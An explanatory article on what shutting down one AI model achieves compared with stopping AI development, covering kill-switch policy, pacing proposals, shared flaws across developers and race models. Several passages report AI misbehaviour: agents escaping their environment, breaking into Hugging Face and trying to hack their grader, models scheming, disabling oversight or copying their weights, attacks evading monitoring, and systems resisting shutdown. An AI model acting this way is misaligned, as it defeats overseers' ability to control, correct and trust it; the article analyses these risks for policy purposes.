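# Shutting Down One AI System and Stopping AI Development as a Whole

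## What can be stopped, from one running model to worldwide development

Shutting down an AI system ends the operation of one program or product, while stopping AI development stops companies, states and research groups from building new and more capable systems. People use the phrase "switch it off" for both, and often shift between the two meanings when arguing about the dangers of AI. The difference matters most to people who fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and who think a sufficiently capable misaligned system could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

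### The objection and the reply

To many people, turning off a dangerous AI looks like the obvious remedy. Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked a guest speaker on AI whether this could be done, as the speaker recalls in *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In April 2026, Fox Business asked President Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a "kill switch", a way to stop a system at once, and he answered that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). On another occasion he sounded surer that the means already existed, saying that we "always have something to stop them", as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

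Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment to a cyber security bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment would let a minister order data centres in the UK to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. Supporters in the House of Lords called such a kill switch a "vital safety net", as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

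The usual objection to the switch is that other people will build the same thing, so it might achieve little even if it works. The British government rejected the proposal in September 2026, and its Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd (2026), *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported a blunter version, that a Britain with the switch would still face superintelligences (AIs far better than people at nearly every mental task) created by Americans. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a switch held by one country would be largely ineffective unless it also involved the companies that provide AI and the infrastructure it runs on, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne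 inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report on the upcoming vote.

This reply makes a factual claim, that many independent actors can build dangerous AI and that most would carry on if one stopped. Its force depends on how far that is true, and it does not settle which policy to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, conclude that governments must stop everyone. On the book's website, in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they write that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "doesn't have the power to save the world". Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, takes a similar view of the competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier* but concludes that the right course is to build AI more slowly. He argues that not building it either deprives people of its benefits or "simply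 places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

The competition problem would remain even if operators noticed the trouble in time, ordered a shutdown and saw the system stop. A successful shutdown is already a large assumption. *Can't we just unplug it?* describes six properties that could make a system hard to turn off: it might gain power too fast for anyone to react, gain power too quietly to be noticed, run in many places at once, have people who depend on it, be able to defend itself, or copy itself. Dahlgren's *Just switch it off* adds that a model might behave well during training because it would otherwise be deleted. Operators might also fail to notice the trouble. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitoring ten times; half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only 8 were caught in all ten.

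### Models, weights, training and compute

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as the next words of a reply, a piece of computer code or an instruction to another program. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a set of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions or more. Computers, rather than people, set these numbers during training. They adjust the weights little by little, over enormous quantities of text and other examples, so that the outputs come closer to what the training process rewards. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict its data. Later stages train it to answer questions or carry out tasks.

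Training and running AI models both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For years, developers' most dependable way to get a more capable model has been to use more compute on it. Amodei describes this regularity, known as the scaling laws, as an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power, with over a decade of evidence behind it. His description goes further than the published laws, which mostly concern how steadily a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. The link from lower error to general ability rests on experience with successive models. Either way, a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) needs a great many chips, which is why so many proposals for stopping AI involve chips and data centres.

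Once training ends, a model's weights are a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, or thousands of copies of it at once. Deployment means putting the model to use, usually by offering it over the internet while the company keeps the weights on servers it controls. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall these open-weight models afterwards. Many models now work as agents, taking actions such as running code or sending messages over long stretches without a person approving each one.

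Misalignment can arise because training rewards a model's behaviour without directly specifying its aims. Developers can see that a model performs well on the training examples, but they have limited ability to tell from its weights what it would pursue in different circumstances. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

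### Who builds frontier models in late 2026

The leading American companies are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and younger firms compete with them. The number of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, gives a rough idea of how many people do this work. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building frontier models, including the start-up Thinking Machines and the London firm Inherent Laboratories. On 2 August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

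Chinese companies form the other large group. DeepSeek and Alibaba, among the best known, have both published open-weight models. In June 2026 China was still releasing open-weight models that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and was moving closer to an equivalent of Anthropic's stronger Mythos line, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has a commercial interest in how people see the race, but his rivals' release schedules fit the estimate.

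States act mostly as regulators and customers, though some fund their own models, as Abu Dhabi's government did with its Falcon series. Some nonprofits and universities train smaller models and publish the weights, and many more people train published weights further. People in this last group rarely work at the frontier, but they can still matter because they can start from what others have released.

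### Seven levels of stopping

AI could be stopped at several levels, from one running program to all research worldwide. The levels differ in who has the power to act and how much is left afterward.

| What stops | Who can stop it | What continues | How quickly it can restart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy | The user, the customer's administrator, or the company serving the model | Every other copy of the same model | Seconds | A commercial switch that halts one agent |
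| One deployed model | The company that serves it, or a government with legal power over that company | The weights, the company's other models, rivals' models | As soon as the company restores access | Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, on a US government order |
| A model's weights | Everyone who holds a copy, acting together | The code, data, chips and staff that produced them | At once from a surviving copy; otherwise after a new training run | Deletion of a rogue model, as Dahlgren imagines it |
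| One training run | The company's management | Models already in use, and other research | On the management's decision | Anthropic's delay of its next model from November 2026 to January |
| One company's whole programme | Its management and board, or its government | Every other developer's work | Weeks or months, while staff and chips remain | OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, which covered only parts of its work |
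| All developers in a country | The national government | Development abroad | With a new law or order | A proposed US pause on improving frontier models |
| All developers everywhere | No single body; the governments that host developers and chips, together | Existing models, if the rules allow them | When one capable state withdraws | The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want |

Products for the lowest level already exist. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It blocks the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the agent needs. OpenAI rebuilt its own emergency procedure after agents running on its models escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A monitoring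 system now alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Axios reports that the company wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases. These measures leave the model itself unchanged, so the next customer to open a session gets the same weights.

The clearest case of a deployed model being shut down came in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order restricting foreigners' access to a technology, that covered its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) identifies the Commerce Department as the sender. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, explains that the company could not comply quickly without disabling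 both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic also said the capability that seemed to have worried the government, finding flaws in a body of software, was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an interest in making that argument, and the government gave no detailed account of its reasons. Even so, the order removed two products and left competing ones on sale. The administration lifted the restrictions eighteen days later, and customers had Fable 5 back the next day, which was possible only because no one had destroyed the weights.

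Dahlgren uses "switching off" to mean deleting a model's weights, which is the first level at which the model cannot simply be brought back. If one company has kept the model on its own servers, management can order the deletion, provided that it knows where all the backups are and that nobody has stolen a copy. Nobody can give such an order for an open-weight model. Even after a complete deletion, the company could train a similar model with the same data and methods, probably at lower cost because its engineers have learned from their earlier mistakes.

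Stopping a training run, or anything broader, affects models that do not yet exist. Anthropic said it was delaying pretraining of its next model to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. No leading developer has yet stopped its entire programme, although Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

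How much a national government can stop depends on which companies are in its territory. The United States government could stop most of the companies at the frontier, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could do so "with essentially no further preparation". The project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference, or running finished models, for outside customers. A company could still sell its chatbot but would have no chips free to train a better one, and any compute that customers did not use would stand idle. The project acknowledges that the rule has gaps, since companies could generate training data in advance and store it, and human engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

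Britain is in a weaker position because most frontier developers answer to other governments. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By the end of November, Burnham was calling for nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This principle falls well short of a halt to AI development.

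A worldwide stop would need many governments to take part, and the treaty proposals differ in how they would bind those governments. Some would build control into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off the compute. It noted that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip carried the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares support switches in chips as a cheap extra measure but say these would not solve the problem alone, since there may be no warning before the disaster.

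*Can a technology really be stopped?* describes a ban that is narrower than its reputation. The ban would end research toward more capable general systems but allow existing chatbots and self-driving cars, as well as medical AI under supervision. People who speak of "stopping AI" tend to miss that a complete halt to development would not switch off a dangerous model already in service. Somebody would have to do that separately, at one of the three lowest levels.

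### Why success at one level does not carry upward

Each thing in the table comes from the one below it. A running copy comes from the weights, the weights from a training run, the run from a company's programme, and the programme from methods, chips and trained people that the whole industry draws on. Stopping one of these leaves its source in place, and the source can produce a replacement. For the same reason, restarting takes longer when the stop removes something that takes long to make.

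Authority at one level does not extend to the next either. The engineer who can end a process usually cannot cancel a product, and the chief executive who can cancel it has no say over a rival's. Under Sobel's amendment, a British minister could order the closure of a data centre in Slough but not one in Virginia. Each wider shutdown therefore requires persuading or compelling people who have not agreed to it. *Can't we just unplug it?* raises a related difficulty. People who rely on a system for their livelihood or comfort have reason to resist its removal, so it becomes unclear who the "we" is that intends to unplug it. Wider shutdowns affect more of these people.

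As an illustration, the AI Futures Project imagines three frontier companies, each running about a 1% risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover while under strict supervision. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a takeover within *m* months is 1 − 0.99^(3*m*). Over eighteen months this is about 42%, close to the 40% that the project gives for the whole transition. Permanently closing one company would lower the chance to 1 − 0.99^(2*m*), or about 30% over the same period. That reduction matters a great deal if human survival is at stake, but most of the risk remains. The project offers its inputs only as examples and says it is highly uncertain about them. The calculation also assumes that the closure doesn't lead the other two companies to speed up or slow down.

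The share of the risk removed by closing one company depends on whether the companies' risks are independent. If a model became dangerous through a mistake peculiar to one company, the others may be running much less risk, and shutting that company down removes more than a third of the total. If the fault comes from methods that all the companies use, the next model of the same strength may well have it too, whoever trains it. Pachocki's remark that no laboratory has solved alignment suggests the second possibility, though it is one scientist's judgement and he was speaking about the pace of scaling, not about any particular failure.

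A stop in one place can sometimes slow AI development elsewhere. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) and less advanced methods to steal. Lifland, who works at the project, hopes an American pause would also signal seriousness to the Chinese government. These effects would not stop a competitor completely, because it could continue with the models and chips it already has.

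### Pacing is not a halt

Much of the argument in the second half of 2026 is about slowing AI development, which people in the field call pacing. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Pacing delays more capable models while work on them continues, whereas a halt stops that work until someone permits it again.

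The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for less than a shutdown of one system or a halt to all development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes their statement as a request for American help in building the tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. Individual signers wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the coming burst of AI progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival required a coordinated slowdown.

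The project's own proposals range from pausing AI development to limiting its speed. Under its pause, 100% of compute goes to outside customers. A second proposal gives customers at least 70%, reserves 25% for safety research that companies must publish, and leaves 5% for making models more capable. The publication rule spares regulators the nearly impossible task of judging whether a given experiment serves safety or capability, because a company that used the published share for capability research would pay the whole cost and hand the results to its competitors. Another proposal leaves compute unrestricted but bars companies from using a model in AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. This targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. The last proposal sets a ceiling on risk, such as the 1% a month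 above, and lets independent assessors decide how fast each company may develop AI.

Amodei favours pacing and rejects a halt, which he has called "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that this matters enormously when a sizable number of actors can build it. Lifland and his colleagues would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and go back to slow development only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. They think that making superintelligence safe needs many years, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long.

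Pacing is harder to enforce than a halt. A regulator enforcing a total stop only has to find out whether anyone is training a frontier model. To enforce a pace, it must measure how capable unreleased models are, check what each block of chips is doing, and catch companies whose models deliberately underperform in tests. The AI Futures Project therefore treats a pause as the easiest measure to start with, and as a stopgap until the tools for finer control exist.

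## What remains after one dangerous model is shut down

A successful shutdown ends the harm the system was doing, such as attacks on computer networks. Deleting the weights, where possible, keeps anyone from stealing the model or putting it back into service. Both matter even if nothing else changes.

Nearly everything that went into the model survives a shutdown. The company still has the code for the training method that produced the fault, its engineers still know how the method works, and rivals probably use something similar. Staff can start again or take jobs elsewhere, and the chips can be used for another training run or rented to someone else. Customers still want the work done and can buy it from another company, as they could while Anthropic's two models were off the market in June 2026. A shutdown also doesn't reverse what the model has already done, such as writing code that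 now runs in other people's systems.

Knowledge is probably the hardest of these to remove. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the formula for building powerful AI "incredibly simple" and says such systems almost emerge by themselves from the right data and enough computation. Training a frontier model takes more skill than that suggests, but the basic method is public, and people would still know it after a model was deleted.

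### One developer among six

Suppose six developers are building frontier models, and each has a 10% chance, over some period, of producing a system that causes a catastrophe. These figures are illustrative; nobody knows the real ones. If the risks are independent, as in the AI Futures Project's example of three companies, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. Removing one developer lowers it to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

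Closing one developer lowers the total risk by only 6 percentage points, although that developer's own risk was 10%. In many of the cases where it would have caused a catastrophe, one of the other five does so anyway. Bringing the total below 25% would require closing four of the six developers. Halving every developer's risk while all six kept working would reduce the total to 26%, slightly lower than the 27% from closing three.

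A company that has just had to shut down a dangerous model may well be riskier than its rivals. If its risk were 40% and that of each of the other five were 10%, the total would be 65% before it closed and 41% afterwards. Closing the riskiest developer therefore reduces the total much more than closing an average one, but the risk from the other five remains.

The 10% figure is an input, and better methods would lower it. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", but Lifland expects that to take many years of slowdown.

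### Flaws that developers share

The calculation also assumes that each developer makes its own mistakes, but there is a fair amount of evidence against this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On Helm, a public leaderboard with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Having the same developer added about 2 percentage points of agreement on Helm, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. The most accurate models therefore agreed most when they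 were wrong, even when different companies had built them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Possible causes are overlapping internet training text, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture.

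According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), any claim that models agree too much relies on an assumption about how often they would agree in some ideal world. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Shared wrong answers on a quiz are also weak evidence that models share dangerous aims.

Tests of deceptive behaviour come closer to the kind of flaw at issue. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta schemed to pursue a goal given in their instructions. They introduced subtle errors, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy what they took to be their own weights. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, later found covert actions in models from those four companies and from xAI.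 Training against such behaviour reduced it substantially but did not eliminate it. The experimenters designed the situations to elicit this behaviour, and the models are now old, but the same fault appeared in models from all five companies.

A shared flaw changes the six-developer calculation. The table compares three cases, and in each one every developer has a 10% risk when considered alone. In the first case, the developers have only separate faults. In the second, there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all six systems catastrophic, and separate faults make up the rest of each developer's 10%. In the third, the shared flaw is the only source of risk. Each figure is the chance that at least one of the developers still at work builds a catastrophic system.

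| Source of the risk | All six continue | One closes before any trouble | Operators catch one dangerous model; the other five carry on | Operators catch one dangerous model; the other five remove any common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults only | 47% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Half common, half separate | 31% | 28% | 62% | 24% |
| Common flaw only | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

If the flaw is common to everyone, closing one developer in advance achieves nothing. Discovering one dangerous model also makes it more likely that the others are dangerous. In the second case, the discovery raises the chance that the flaw is common from 5% to 50%, so the figure for the remaining five rises to 62%. The shutdown does not cause that increase, but it removes only the system whose fault people have already noticed, and the other five are still running. Knowledge of the fault helps if it reaches the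 other developers and they act on it.

A company might keep the details of a fault to itself to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, or because a full description would help attackers. Its rivals have a motive to treat the fault as unique to that company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as the failure of one company. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. He reported similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and said that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. He could have used the episode against a competitor, so his statement is better evidence of a common problem than a similar one from OpenAI would have been.

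Using another company's model to look for the flaw may not work well either. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise treats different company labels as weak evidence that two models fail independently.

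If people believed a finding that a model was dangerous, it could discourage developers from building others like it, as well as prompting repairs. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people eat very little sand, without any treaty, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest. If developers came to accept that a certain kind of AI would kill them along with everyone else, most would have a similar reason not to build it. She acknowledges that irrational people and people with unusual values might still do so.

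### "If we stop, someone else will build it"

A developer with doubts can take the small effect of one closure as a reason to carry on. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Yudkowsky makes much the same prediction in a passage that Grace quotes, where he writes that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

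Philosophers use the term "replaceability" for the separate question of whether such a prediction justifies taking part. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a graduate who could become a doctor in a poor country and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, a slightly less able applicant would take it and save nine, so Sophie's contribution is one life a week. On this view, an engineer who joins an oil company is likewise responsible only for the emissions beyond those her replacement would have caused.

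The subtraction depends on a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. The number of frontier AI developers isn't fixed. A company that joins six existing developers usually makes seven, which in the illustration raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 47% to 52%. The newcomer counts as a replacement only if it keeps another company out or takes chips, staff and customers that a rival would have had.

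How much a company's departure would slow the field depends largely on its position. A company is easy to replace if rivals are a few months behind, know its methods, and can take over its chips and customers. By Amodei's estimate of the gaps between companies, this describes an American developer in third or fourth place fairly well. A leader is harder to replace, because others copy its published work, hire its staff and train on its models' outputs. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If that is right, the leader's departure would slow the field, even if only by months.

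Grace thinks people are too quick to dismiss such delays. In her view, discussions of AI risk tend to treat any pressure as unlimited, so that a temporary delay counts as none. She also doubts that demand for a technology guarantees that somebody will build it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Most countries have held back from human cloning without needing an explicit agreement. These cases count against the idea that every valuable technology arrives on schedule, but they are weaker evidence about AI now, when several well-funded companies are already building it.

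Even a replaceable developer needs a further argument to justify taking part. MacAskill defends work in controversial industries mainly for people who give away much of what they earn. He requires either that nobody ends up worse off than they would under the replacement, or that the harm is an unintended side effect of a much larger good. His main example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. A company that argues only that its rivals would have done the same has not shown that it does less harm than they would, or that it does any good. MacAskill also declines to extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

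Some objections to taking part do not depend on results. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory and knows that the next candidate would do the work far more zealously. Williams held that George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the work goes against his deepest commitments, and MacAskill accepts this. An AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone is in much the same position.

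Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. Each of six similar developers could therefore feel only slightly responsible, although together they account for the whole 47%.

Amodei's fuller defence of Anthropic is that it makes the rest of the industry safer. Other companies can adopt its published safety methods, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Suppose a careful seventh developer carries a 2% risk and lowers the risk from each of the other six from 10% to 8%. The total risk falls from 47% to 41%, the same as if one of the six had closed. But if competition from the newcomer makes the others hurry and raises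 their risk to 12% each, the total becomes 54%. In both cases the newcomer's effect on its rivals matters far more than its own carefulness. That effect is hard to measure, and most of the testimony for it comes from the company itself.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Predictions about rivals can also be wrong. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

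Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give this as a possible example of a general problem. When each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person with the highest opinion of the step decides for all of them. They compare this with an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

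In their model, *N* agents each want to act only if the action would be good for everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value, *V*. Each agent's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and an agent acting alone goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative, each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly estimating that it is positive, and the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is the same formula as for the six developers, except that *p* is now the chance of a misjudgment. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then *p* is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is then about 50% with four agents and about 65% with six. This risk exists even though no agent is selfish and their estimates are right on average.

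AI developers partly fit this description. If five of them judge a training run too dangerous and the sixth disagrees, the run goes ahead. The sixth may also stand to earn a great deal from the run, which makes it more likely to misjudge the run as safe. The theoretical model leaves out this incentive. However, developers read the same research and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent. Each extra developer therefore adds less to the risk that one of them misjudges alone, but the whole group is more likely to be wrong together.

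Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could pool their information, or each could demand a more favourable estimate before acting. If values of *V* are typically centred on zero and spread as widely as the errors, the best threshold for acting rises from 0 for a single agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that agents who know how fallible they are can correct for the curse, so it is not inherent to agents. To do this well, each developer would need to know roughly how many others could act and whether they were correcting too.

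The remaining option is to defer to a group or an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled guidelines for the work. Bostrom and colleagues note two difficulties with deferring that also apply to AI. Deferring to national law creates the same problem among nations, because the most optimistic nation then decides. A vote among those able to act leaves out people who thought the project a bad idea and so never acquired the means to pursue it. A poll of the heads of AI companies would have this defect, since people who considered the work too dangerous mostly did not found one.

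*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to an admission in the original paper that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that past societies may have had too much conformity for other reasons. The historical objection also loses some force when a mistake would be permanent. A government can recover from an unwise leak, but the people most worried about AI think a mistake with AI would be permanent.

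The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent. Whoever has the lowest opinion of the project can block it, just as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. An agreement to halt AI development has this problem if it fails whenever one capable developer stays out. The developer most optimistic about AI, who would have gone ahead alone, is also the one most likely to refuse to sign.

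## Why competing developers keep going

A developer that fears its own technology may still keep building it, because pausing alone gives up the rewards of winning and may not remove the danger. In July 2026 Axios called the American AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In game theory, this means that each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, so neither will keep a promise to stop unless someone enforces it. Game theory also describes situations in which each side would gladly stop if it could trust the other to do the same.

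### Build or pause

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model in which two developers each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes and both score 0. If only one builds, it succeeds with probability 1 − *q* and gains *W*, which the other loses. With probability *q*, the builder loses control of its system and both suffer a catastrophe worth *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the outcome.

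Suppose *W* is 10 and *D* is −90, so a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, a developer that builds alone expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, and its rival expects −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = −14. The table gives the results at 5% and 20% risk, with A's score first in each pair.

| | 5% risk: B pauses | 5% risk: B builds | 20% risk: B pauses | 20% risk: B builds |
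|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

At a 5% risk, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B pauses (5 against 0) or builds (−4.5 against −14), and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and each expects −4.5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by pausing together.

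At a 20% risk, A now prefers to pause if B pauses (0 against −10), but still prefers to build if B builds (−18 against −26). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each hunt rabbits instead if they doubt the other will turn up. The outcomes in which both pause or both build are stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone.

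The game changes type when building alone stops being worthwhile, at *q* = *W*/(*W* + |*D*|). This threshold is 10% with the figures above. It would be 1% if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two were equally large. How bad it is to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a developer building alone cannot lose.

That loss does affect how much trust a pause needs. At a 20% risk, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to pause. If the loss were 30 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 62%. At a 12% risk, just above the crossover, it would be 81% even with a loss of 10. An agreement between two developers in a stag hunt needs no punishments in principle, but each must be able to check that the other has stopped.

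### How careful to be: "Racing to the Precipice"

Real developers also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical model of that choice. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

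The winner's system works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If *μ* is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that skipping precautions rarely changes which one wins. If *μ* is small, a team can overtake most of its rivals by taking a little more risk.

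Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
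- Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. The expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- In the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to work. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or complete safety if *μ* is at least *ne*. The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*ne*). More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to pay for its own carelessness, while the reward for cutting a corner stays the same.

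The next table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

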